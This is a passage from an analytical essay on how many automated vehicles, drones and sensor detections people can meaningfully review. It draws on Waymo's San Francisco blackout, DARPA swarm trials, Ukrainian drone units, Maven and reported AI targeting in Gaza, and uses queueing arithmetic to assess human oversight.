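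In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and the company suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

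If 829 cars had sent requests at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents with no other work would have needed five and a half minutes to reach the last car. Keeping the longest wait to a minute would have taken about 277 agents, four times the usual staff. Cars could also send another request at the next dark junction. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark blackout areas, so that cars send fewer of them. Reducing requests is cheaper than keeping 200 extra agents for a rare evening, but the software then makes more of these decisions without an agent.

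Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. An ordinary shared queue treats them separately because agents answer whichever request comes next.

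Waymo's phone line for emergency services became overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that a Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to give the number of stalled vehicles at a January hearing, citing trade secrets. It published the count of stops three weeks later. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that in March, Waymo's representatives still couldn't tell city supervisors how many extra staff it had hired for surges. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) notes that by September the company was operating in 13 metropolitan areas without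 disclosing its fleet sizes. The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent may therefore be out of date.

Missy Cummings, one of the researchers behind the four-drone experiment, said the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). In March 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was preparing a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, press release, 2026).

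### A car can wait, but a target may not

A robotaxi that stops at a blocked street can usually still use the right answer five minutes later. The delay annoys passengers and holds up traffic, and it can be dangerous if the car is blocking an ambulance. The car can withdraw its question if the road clears. When it gets advice, its software checks the suggested path against current sensor data.

An armed drone that needs human consent can't proceed without an answer. If the target is a truck that drives into a garage after 60 seconds, an answer at 61 seconds is useless. A robotaxi company can also take cars off the road when its agents fall behind, but a commander under attack can't control how many targets the enemy sends.

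The mean wait is therefore a reasonable measure for robotaxis, but a weapons team needs to know how many answers come too late. With a one-minute deadline, more than a third would be late, even in the shared queue with 90 drones per operator.

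## What have field trials and combat shown about one person running a swarm?

Swarm control is meant to reduce each person's work, rather than spread referrals over more people as pooling does. A swarm is a group of platforms that coordinate among themselves and take orders as a group. For example, an operator might tell 20 drones to search a building, and software then decides which drone looks at which wall. In a field trial, one person directed more than 150 vehicles this way. Reports from combat describe far smaller groups, in which people do a different job.

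### What a group order saves

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the swarm system of the US defence company Northrop Grumman. It compares ways of commanding robots by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If each robot works independently and needs its own orders, 100 robots take ten times as much effort as ten. Effort can grow even faster when robots have to coordinate closely. An operator using two robots to push a box by its corners, for instance, has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. But if one order covers the whole group, effort hardly depends on the group's size, because all the robots share a single interaction time, in fan-out terms.

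Giving orders is only part of the job, though. Roughly,

operator's work per hour = orders × time per order + vehicles × (failures per vehicle × time per failure + referrals per vehicle × time per review)

Suppose an operator gives ten group orders an hour, each taking a minute. Each vehicle gets stuck once every ten hours and takes a minute to free, and refers 1.2 cases an hour that take 30 seconds each, as in the running example:

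| Vehicles | Orders | Failures | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 min | 10 min | 60 min |
| 200 | 10 min | 20 min | 120 min |

Only the time spent on orders stays constant as the swarm grows. More capable vehicles would reduce the time spent on failures, but with 100 vehicles, reviews alone fill the hour. Monitoring can stay manageable if the display shows vehicles in groups and highlights problems. The number of vehicles may still matter to someone who has to notice one missing drone, as participants had to in the experiment by Hunt and colleagues.

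### Two teams in a mock town

The largest trials were part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which DARPA started in 2017. The program aimed to let small infantry units use large groups of air and ground robots in cities (DARPA, 2021). Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete system. The final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

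Raytheon's team had planned for at least 250 physical vehicles but ended up with 183, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 small drones (*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023)). The most expensive vehicle cost about $3,900. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and could not see the real vehicles.

Before each session, the team wrote a mission plan with several phases, which the commander started by pressing virtual buttons. The commander could also select a building and order surveillance of it, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes. A drone with a low battery could request a replacement and fly back. A stuck vehicle first tried to free itself, and the commander stepped in only if that failed. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the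 roboticist Julie Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

### How hard did the commanders work?

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer their title's question with "Yes!" They studied two commanders over 12 sessions. Because of rain, four of the sessions were held in a hotel conference room and used only simulated vehicles. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017.

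The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from signals such as heart rate, breathing and speech. The average was about 47 on the scale that the Wing delivery study later used, below the overload level of 60. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes in nearly 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 sessions, but the longest spell lasted only four minutes and 15 seconds.

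The number of vehicles was a poor guide to how often this happened:

| Session | Commander | Vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 1 pm | A | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 3 pm | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | A | About 90 physical, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, visitors watching | B | 91 physical | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after they left | B | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 4.7% |

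On 16 November, the team launched everything at once to show visitors as much activity as possible. Vehicles blocked one another, and the commander intervened earlier than usual to clear them. The commander also had to work out whether each returning vehicle had finished its task or been disabled by mock enemies. The longest overload came the next day, when the network was failing and the commander was trying to give orders to only 30 simulated vehicles.

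Commander A reported feeling "red lined" when software couldn't be trusted to choose the vehicles and each one had to be picked by hand. In some sessions, the commander had to select only simulated drones because real ones stood in the launch area near safety staff, and picking one by mistake could have endangered them. At another point, when position reports were at least half a minute out of date, the commander described "flying blind". In both situations, the commander had to worry about individual vehicles instead of controlling them as a group.

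The workload percentages are reported to one decimal place, but they are less certain than that. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising a single drone. They used the same average whether the commander was watching ten vehicles or 100. This may have made the estimates too low for large swarms, because watching is probably the part of the job most likely to grow with the swarm. Stress, particularly in front of visitors, could have pushed the estimates up by raising the commanders' heart rates.

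Results from two developers who used the interface every week can't show how an ordinary soldier would cope. The paper also reports workload but not how many targets the swarm found, missed or handled wrongly, so it can't show whether supervision got worse as the swarm grew.

### How many vehicles were moving, and who helped?

The "100" in the paper's title includes simulated vehicles, at least in the sessions it describes in detail. During the 35-minute display for visitors, 74 different physical vehicles launched, many of them more than once, so at most 74 could have been active at once. The number active fell steeply as mock enemies disabled them. Over the rest of that session, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, including simulated ones. On 17 November, the commander had more than 100 vehicles on task at once, all of them simulated.

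The largest session had 140 physical vehicles and 50 simulated ones, but it had two commanders, who divided the area into east and west. Together they sent out 110 vehicles. Commander A felt that sharing command reduced the workload, while Commander B felt that it increased it, because they had to talk more and work out whose vehicles were active near the boundary.

Even in the other sessions, the single commander had help from other people. Staff laid out the vehicles, changed drone batteries every 10 to 20 minutes of flight, watched for safety problems and ran the central software. One person walked through the launch area with a device that reactivated disabled drones. Another team member told the commander which plans and orders to issue, such as which building to search.

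Taranta and colleagues report a higher figure for Northrop Grumman's team, with one user controlling 174 physical vehicles at Fort Campbell, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They claim a ratio of more than 150 to one. Adams and colleagues count 181 vehicles for that team in a joint session, which makes the figure plausible, but neither number is enough to tell how many vehicles were moving at once.

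This team divided the work among five roles, each with about as much as it had found one person could handle without overload. A swarm commander set the mission and changed the plan, and a swarm operator turned the plan into orders. A health engineer monitored the network and the condition of individual vehicles. A field operations officer and support staff launched, recovered and repaired them. The operator could ask the health engineer to diagnose an error or to take over command of a single vehicle. In the formula above, this means the operator still handled the group orders but could pass on many of the failures. The claimed ratio of 150 to one therefore counts only the person giving orders and leaves out the other staff a swarm needs.

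### Did anyone judge uncertain targets?

In OFFSET, the targets were AprilTags, which are printed square codes similar to QR codes. A tag on a wall might represent a civilian, an armed enemy, a bomb or a clue to where someone was hiding. A vehicle's camera read the code, and software looked up its meaning in a table and triggered any necessary response, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred object was a gun or a pipe. The commander saw the results as icons on a map, with the least relevant ones already filtered out.

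DARPA chose the tags so the teams could concentrate on building large swarms. The commanders still made important decisions, such as where to search next and when to start the next phase. The number of those decisions depends mostly on the mission, but the number of doubtful images tends to grow with the number of cameras.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that workload could rise if recognition were less reliable or if the display had to show how confident the software was, but they say one can only hypothesise about how much. At the running example's rates, reviews for 174 vehicles would take 104 minutes of the operator's time every hour, not counting the time spent giving orders.

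The network would have been another obstacle. The team tried live video in earlier exercises, but poor images, limited bandwidth and lost connections made it of little use outdoors. Vehicles inside buildings had no contact at all, so a reviewer could not have looked at a doubtful object there until the vehicle came out.

### What combat units do

In July 2026, Robert Tollast wrote in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that current technology is best described as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". He means that one person controls several machines, which may react to simple events such as jamming but don't work out a response together. He also wrote that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials but not on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

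A Wall Street Journal report seems to contradict this. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* relays the report's claim that Ukraine uses such swarms routinely. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. The report concerns software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Ukrainian sources say the software has been used in more than 100 missions, usually with three to eight drones, and the company has tested it with up to 25. Military experts quoted in the report reserve the term "full-scale swarm" for hundreds of drones acting together.

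In a typical Swarmer mission, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. A person marks the area and authorises an attack once a target has been identified. The drones then coordinate to select which one attacks and when, and if one fails, another takes over.

A crew of three runs the mission: a planner, a navigator and a pilot. With three drones, that is one drone per person, and even with eight it is fewer than three. The software still saves a lot of labour, because the same strike used to take nine people. But the saving comes from coordinating the drones' work and is not evidence that one person can judge many targets. Because the drones choose when to attack, the authorisation can also be out of date by the time they strike, as can any answer from a remote reviewer.

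Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, has a higher ratio, with up to five bombers assigned to one pilot. Euromaidan Press, relaying the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka, reports that the unit's targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site and that the pilot is needed only for the few minutes of each strike.

With a 50-minute round trip and a three-minute attack, the simple fan-out formula gives nearly 18 bombers per pilot. Five bombers would keep the pilot busy for only 15 minutes of each 53-minute cycle. The account doesn't explain why the unit stops at five. Possible reasons include the number of bombers available, the crews needed to load them, and the need for spare time in case attacks go wrong.

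In an August 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert, an American cavalry troop used 11 drones, three of which ran on swarm software that let one operator fly all three (DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026)).

China makes a far larger claim, that one command vehicle of its Atlas system can control up to 96 drones. The figure is unverified, and a command vehicle may hold several operators. An American experiment shows how easily one control station can be mistaken for one operator. RUSI describes researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School controlling 50 drones from one ground station in 2015. Taranta and colleagues report that a team of two controlled the drones in what appears to be the same experiment.

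Combat ratios also leave out support staff. Tollast notes that each Ukrainian operator relies on drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering. Automation can add to the support staff. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, told Oboronka that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots takes more people.

### Ratios for movement and ratios for judgment

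| System | Vehicles | People | Task | Human decision on each target? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, Raytheon team | About 90 physical, plus simulated ones | One commander, plus support staff | Search a mock town | No, software read coded tags | Workload estimates for two of the system's developers |
| OFFSET, Northrop Grumman team | 174 physical | One operator, plus four other roles | Search a mock town | No uncertain images, since targets were coded tags | Developers' account of a demonstration |
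| Swarmer | 3–8, tested with 25 | Three | Find and strike positions | Yes, a person authorises the attack | Press report based on Ukrainian sources |
| Lasar's Group | Up to 5 | One pilot, support staff not stated | Long-range bombing | Yes, the pilot lines up each strike | Press account of the unit's practice |
| US Army exercise | 3 | One operator | Fly linked drones | Not reported | Press report |
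| China's Atlas | Up to 96 | One command vehicle, crew unknown | Drone swarm | Unknown | Unverified claim |

The highest ratios of vehicles to operators count the vehicles that one person can send to a destination. These results show that one person can move a large group without being overloaded if the vehicles navigate reliably and other people handle batteries and repairs. The cargo drone system that Ukraine's defence ministry described is similar, since its operator mainly gives the group a destination. Where a person decides on each target, the reported ratios are between one and five vehicles per operator.

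This difference doesn't prove that judgment keeps combat groups small, because Ukrainian units also face jamming, heavy losses and tight budgets. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the drone technology company Sine Engineering, estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A night attack drone that a pilot flies until it locks on costs about $700. A unit might therefore fly five drones simply because it can't afford 50. To isolate the effect of judgment, an experiment would have to give the same operators the same swarm twice, once with coded tags and once with ambiguous images.

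Until then, a planner can use a ratio from OFFSET to help decide how many vehicles one person could send into a town. The planner needs the number of referrals per hour, the review time and the deadline to decide how many reviewers to assign to those vehicles.

### Why staggered strikes help

A bomber pilot can judge each target because they appear one at a time. Spacing the launches removes most of the bunching that causes delays in the simple queue model.

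Leaving some slack between arrivals also helps. Suppose bombers arrive every four minutes and each attack normally takes three. If the first attack takes six minutes, the second bomber waits two minutes and the third waits one. The pilot is back on schedule when the fourth arrives. If bombers arrived every three minutes instead, every later one would wait three minutes near the enemy.

Spacing works only when the operator's side controls the timing. A pilot can schedule attacks on known positions, but not the moment when a reconnaissance drone detects a suspicious truck or enemy missiles arrive. With Sine Engineering's modules, a small drone flies to an observation point by itself, watches for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, and the pilot only has to turn the camera. But if one operator has four such drones on station together, something important could still happen on two screens at once.

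Staggering the drones' arrival also gives up the main military advantage of a swarm. Tollast argues that dozens of drones attacking together could use up a defender's ammunition, and expects repeated volleys would quickly empty the system that protects some Russian armoured vehicles. Drones that arrive minutes apart give the defender time to reload or move.

If 100 drones each needed a 30-second human decision during the final approach, one reviewer would take 50 minutes. To strike with all of them within the same minute, the attackers would need either 50 reviewers or targets that someone could approve before launch, such as buildings.

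## Can people review what large sensor networks flag?

A swarm of 100 drones can already fill one person's hour with reviews, and a network of fixed sensors can be a hundred times larger. Suppose 10,000 cameras and microphones each make ten detections an hour, or 100,000 in total. Ten reviewers share one queue, spend 30 seconds on each case and are busy 70% of the time:

10 reviewers × 120 reviews an hour × 0.7 = 840 cases an hour

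840 / 100,000 = 0.84%

The software therefore has to settle more than 99% of detections without a person. If the ten reviewers looked at every detection, they would have a quarter of a second for each. Giving each detection 30 seconds would take about 1,190 reviewers on duty at all times, which means at least 5,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

Managing the queue better barely increases the share of detections that people can review. When ten people share a queue at 70% utilization, a case waits only about two seconds on average, so they could take more cases. At 90% utilization the average wait is still only 20 seconds, but they can review just 1.08% of detections.

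### Counting objects instead of detections

Many of the 100,000 detections are of the same objects. Ukraine uses networks of microphones to listen for attack drones, and one drone that flies past 20 microphones can set off 20 detections. If each object in the example causes 20 detections on average and software merges them, the reviewers have 5,000 objects an hour to review and can look at 16.8% of them. If the combined evidence takes a minute to review instead of 30 seconds, they can look at 8.4%, which is still ten times the original share.

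Merging can go wrong in two ways. If the software splits one truck into three objects, reviewers waste time checking the same truck repeatedly. If it treats two trucks as one, the second truck never gets its own case. If 2% of objects are lost this way, and ten of the 5,000 objects each hour are real threats, a threat will go without its own case about once every five hours. An enemy could make this happen more often by driving an armed truck close behind a similar harmless one.

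Merging also makes a reviewer's mistake last longer. Twenty separate detections give people several chances to notice a weapon, but once a reviewer has dismissed a merged case, the software may suppress every later detection of that truck. Reviewers could also miss a weapon that the truck picks up after the review. Reopening a case after a set time, or when the object's appearance changes, reduces both risks but uses up some of the time that merging saved.

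### Choosing which footage a person watches

Someone often has to choose which video to watch before there are any detections to review. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed more than the available analysts could view, and some of the footage went unreviewed. Wide-area cameras, which film a whole town from one aircraft, make the shortage of analysts worse.

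Satellites have the same problem. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). But that figure covers every image, and many presumably include large areas of empty sea or desert, so it doesn't indicate how many cases need human review.

*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models a system in which a drone collects clips from several regions and a person judges whether each clip shows something unusual. Software sets how long the person watches each clip, combines the answers for each region, and sends the drone more often to regions that look suspicious.

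The model assumes that the viewer gathers noisy evidence at a steady rate. For a viewer with no earlier suspicion,

chance of a correct answer after time t = Φ(μ√t / σ)

where μ is how fast the evidence builds up, σ is how noisy it is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the values in the paper's example, μ = 0.3 and σ = 1, the viewer is right 83% of the time after 10 units of viewing and 97% after 40. The last 30 units therefore add only 14 percentage points, and as in the earlier model of dropped cases, the software may skip a clip to leave time for others.

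Because the viewer can be wrong, one answer doesn't settle the matter. Each region has a score that starts at zero and can't go below it. A "yes" raises the score by

log(chance of a "yes" if something is there / chance of a "yes" if nothing is)

and a "no" lowers it. When the score reaches 5, the software declares an anomaly. If the viewer judged each clip afresh, this would take four "yes" answers in a row at 83% accuracy, or two at 97%. In the model, though, suspicion carries over from one clip to the next and makes another "yes" more likely, so repeated answers count for less.

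The paper's example has one drone, four regions and a simulated viewer. As the viewer becomes more suspicious of a region, each new clip adds less information, so the software allows the maximum viewing time and a queue builds up. After detecting the anomaly, the software drops all but one of the waiting clips unwatched.

In a large network, the rule for sending the drone would do little to direct it to suspicious regions. Each region's chance of a visit is proportional to e^score / (1 + e^score), which is 0.5 for a quiet region and never more than 1 for a suspicious one. The drone therefore keeps visiting every region, but a suspicious one gets at most twice as many visits as a quiet one. With four regions, a suspicious region's share can rise from 25% to nearly 40%, but with 10,000 it can rise only from one visit in 10,000 to one in 5,000. Srivastava and colleagues describe the rule as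 simple and say that better ones exist, but any rule that concentrates more on suspicious regions gives people fewer chances to find a threat somewhere unexpected.

### How many targets pass through Maven?

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply AI to drone video. Its main product, Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, and vision software draws yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a target, compare the weapons available and order the strike from the same screen. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said that more than 100,000 people used the system by September 2026. That figure includes users who don't review targets.

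The best-known staffing figure comes from US Army exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The head of the US agency for satellite intelligence later said that the smaller team had outperformed the larger one, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The exercises used practice targets, and neither account reports how many targets the team misidentified.

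Much of the staff saving probably came from work other than judgement. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people doing only analysis would have a third as much time for each target. Cukor's figure is a rough recollection, but it suggests that faster data collection can't explain the whole hundredfold reduction in staff.

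Published figures for Maven's speed often count different things. CSIS says the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson as saying that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* relays an official's claim that it can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. The last column below shows how much time each target would get if 20 people were always on duty, as in the Army's exercises, and did nothing but review:

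| Reported figure | What it counts | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | Targets the system can process | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | Recommendations the system can generate | 72 seconds |

Real headquarters may have far more reviewers. Still, any argument about human control that uses these figures has to specify which one, because the time per target varies 24-fold. According to Probasco, the Army's leaders also hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, but that is not a measured rate.

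Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. CSIS writes that analysts validate the software's labels and that the system can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. The targeter's experience is compatible with Cooper's statement, since a person who clicks "accept" is making the final decision. One targeter's experience doesn't show how common this is.

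Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The number of cases was not the problem, since there was only one vehicle to judge, but the account doesn't establish how long anyone spent checking who was inside.

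Shabibi also studied Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The version in The Intercept is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so the rise in deaths could have other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules.

### Twenty seconds per person in Gaza

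Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza in the first ten weeks of the war that began in October 2023, or more than 300 a day, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The Israeli military said it used AI to select many of them, and said a system called the Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics called the system unproven.

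The most serious allegations, made by anonymous Israeli intelligence officers to +972 Magazine, concern Lavender, a system that reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. The officers said that the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims but said it couldn't verify them. According to Longreads' (2024) summary of the original article, one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes the 20 seconds as the time officers took to approve individual strikes.

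The Israeli military denies this. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm, and its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, though this requirement doesn't ensure that they do.

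Outside assessments can settle only part of the dispute. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on a law blog, finds the two accounts partly compatible, since both describe software that gathers information before a person looks at it. The accounts differ on how much analysis came next. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than with accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems.

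If the anonymous figures are right, the size of the list didn't force anyone to review it so quickly. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, which ten reviewers at 70% utilization could finish in 29 hours. Spending half an hour on each person would take 18,500 hours. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could do that in just over three weeks, if the army had enough qualified analysts and the list didn't keep changing. Ynetnews quotes an intelligence officer who said that superiors were always pressing for more targets. If so, the reviews were short partly because of the pace the army demanded, which a commander can change, as well as the volume of data.

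### When is a quick review only nominal?

A review is nominal if the person formally approves a case but has no realistic chance of catching a mistake. Critics of mass targeting argue that all review is nominal when reviewers spend only seconds on each case. A major reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it.

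The earlier experiments had mixed results. Pilots approved proposals that conflicted with their goals, and students accepted many false alarms, but the operators who reliably looked at new schedules changed about a third of them.

Short reviews can also be useful. Participants in Kaza and colleagues' radar experiment needed about 12 seconds per object, and a careful participant made fewer than half as many errors as the software. They had a written rule and could see every fact it required. A reviewer who sees a clear picture of a gun on a truck is in a similar position. But a picture doesn't show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so a reviewer has to read the underlying intelligence. A reviewer who checked only that the person was a man would catch women whom the software had wrongly marked, but none of the wrongly marked men.

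Approval rates are an even poorer guide than review times. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 900 | 90 |
| Catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the right ones | 902 | 20 |

The second and third reviewers approve almost the same share of proposals, although one guesses and the other prevents most of the mistakes. Even a 99% approval rate could be right if the software were that accurate. To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, a unit has to plant proposals it knows are wrong and count how many they approve. Neither the anonymous accounts from Gaza nor the official statements about Maven include such a test.

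### Approving groups and sampling the rest

Defenders of large-scale automation reply that human control doesn't require a person to look at every case. They say a commander can approve a class of target within a certain area and time, have people check a sample of the software's decisions, and save full reviews for the most serious cases.

The ten reviewers could do this with the same working time. At 70% utilization, they have a combined seven hours of review time per hour. They could spend five minutes on each of the 60 most serious objects, which takes five hours, and 30 seconds on each of 240 others chosen at random, which takes two hours. The software would decide on the other 4,700 of the 5,000 merged objects under the commander's rules.

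If the software gets 1% of the less serious cases wrong, it makes about 49 mistakes an hour, and the sample contains two or three of them. In a day, the reviewers would sample 5,760 decisions, enough to measure the error rate well and notice if it rose. According to Probasco, soldiers in the Army's exercises noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. But about 47 mistakes an hour would still take effect unseen. That may be tolerable if the software only decides which trucks to keep filming, since a later check can correct those mistakes, but no one can undo a strike.

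A sample can also be used to justify more than it supports. Ynetnews reports the anonymous sources' claim that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that it was 90% accurate, and that the army then approved its extensive use. Even if that figure is right, about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 don't belong there, and the sample doesn't show which ones. The precision of the estimate also depends on the sample size. If the unit had checked 100 people and found 90 correct, the 95% confidence interval for the number of people wrongly listed would run from about 2,000 to 6,500. Checking more people would narrow that range but wouldn't make the list more accurate.

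Group approval works best when the members of the group are alike in the way that matters. If 100 objects approach a base at the speed and height of missiles, ten minutes spent reviewing the rule for firing at them is more useful than six seconds spent on each. But 100 people may have high scores for different reasons, so a commander who approves everyone above a certain score hasn't judged the evidence against any of them. Someone also has to decide which cases are grave enough for a full review. If software does this and marks an occupied house as an empty building, the house won't get that review.

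Neither military has publicly relied on this defence for its strikes. Cooper says people make every final decision. According to the Israeli statement, analysts examine each target, and civilian harm is never assessed for whole categories. Both militaries therefore accept the critics' standard of case-by-case judgement and claim to meet it. This means group approval and sampling are better supported for choosing what people should look at than for choosing whom to attack.

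### Can a second automated reviewer help?

A second program could check the first and refer only the cases on which they disagree. Suppose each makes a yes-or-no decision on the 5,000 objects and gets 10% wrong. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of each program's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements referred to people | 900 an hour | 500 an hour |
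| Both wrong, so nobody checks | 50 an hour | 250 an hour |

If the programs' mistakes were unrelated, the reviewers would get slightly more than the 840 cases they can handle, and perfect reviewers with enough time would cut the mistakes from 500 an hour to 50. If the programs share half their mistakes, the reviewers have much less work and the system looks more reliable, but five times as many wrong decisions go through unseen. A low rate of disagreement may therefore be a sign that the programs are making the same mistakes.

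Programs that process the same blurred image, or were trained on similar examples, are likely to share mistakes. The risk is greater if the second program receives only the first one's labels, because it cannot check whether a "gun" is actually a length of pipe. According to CSIS, a former Maven official told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections from vision software and find patterns in them. That could expose an implausible detection, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, but if the software consistently misidentifies one kind of truck, the errors might look like a real pattern.

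CSIS also relays an anonymous official's claim that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the number of reviewers didn't grow, each target would get a fiftieth of the human attention it once had. A second program relieves people only if they use the time it saves to examine difficult cases. If commanders use that time to process more targets, the unreviewed decisions will be those on which both programs agreed, instead of those one program made alone. People would then need to sample the agreements too, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss any mistake that both programs made.
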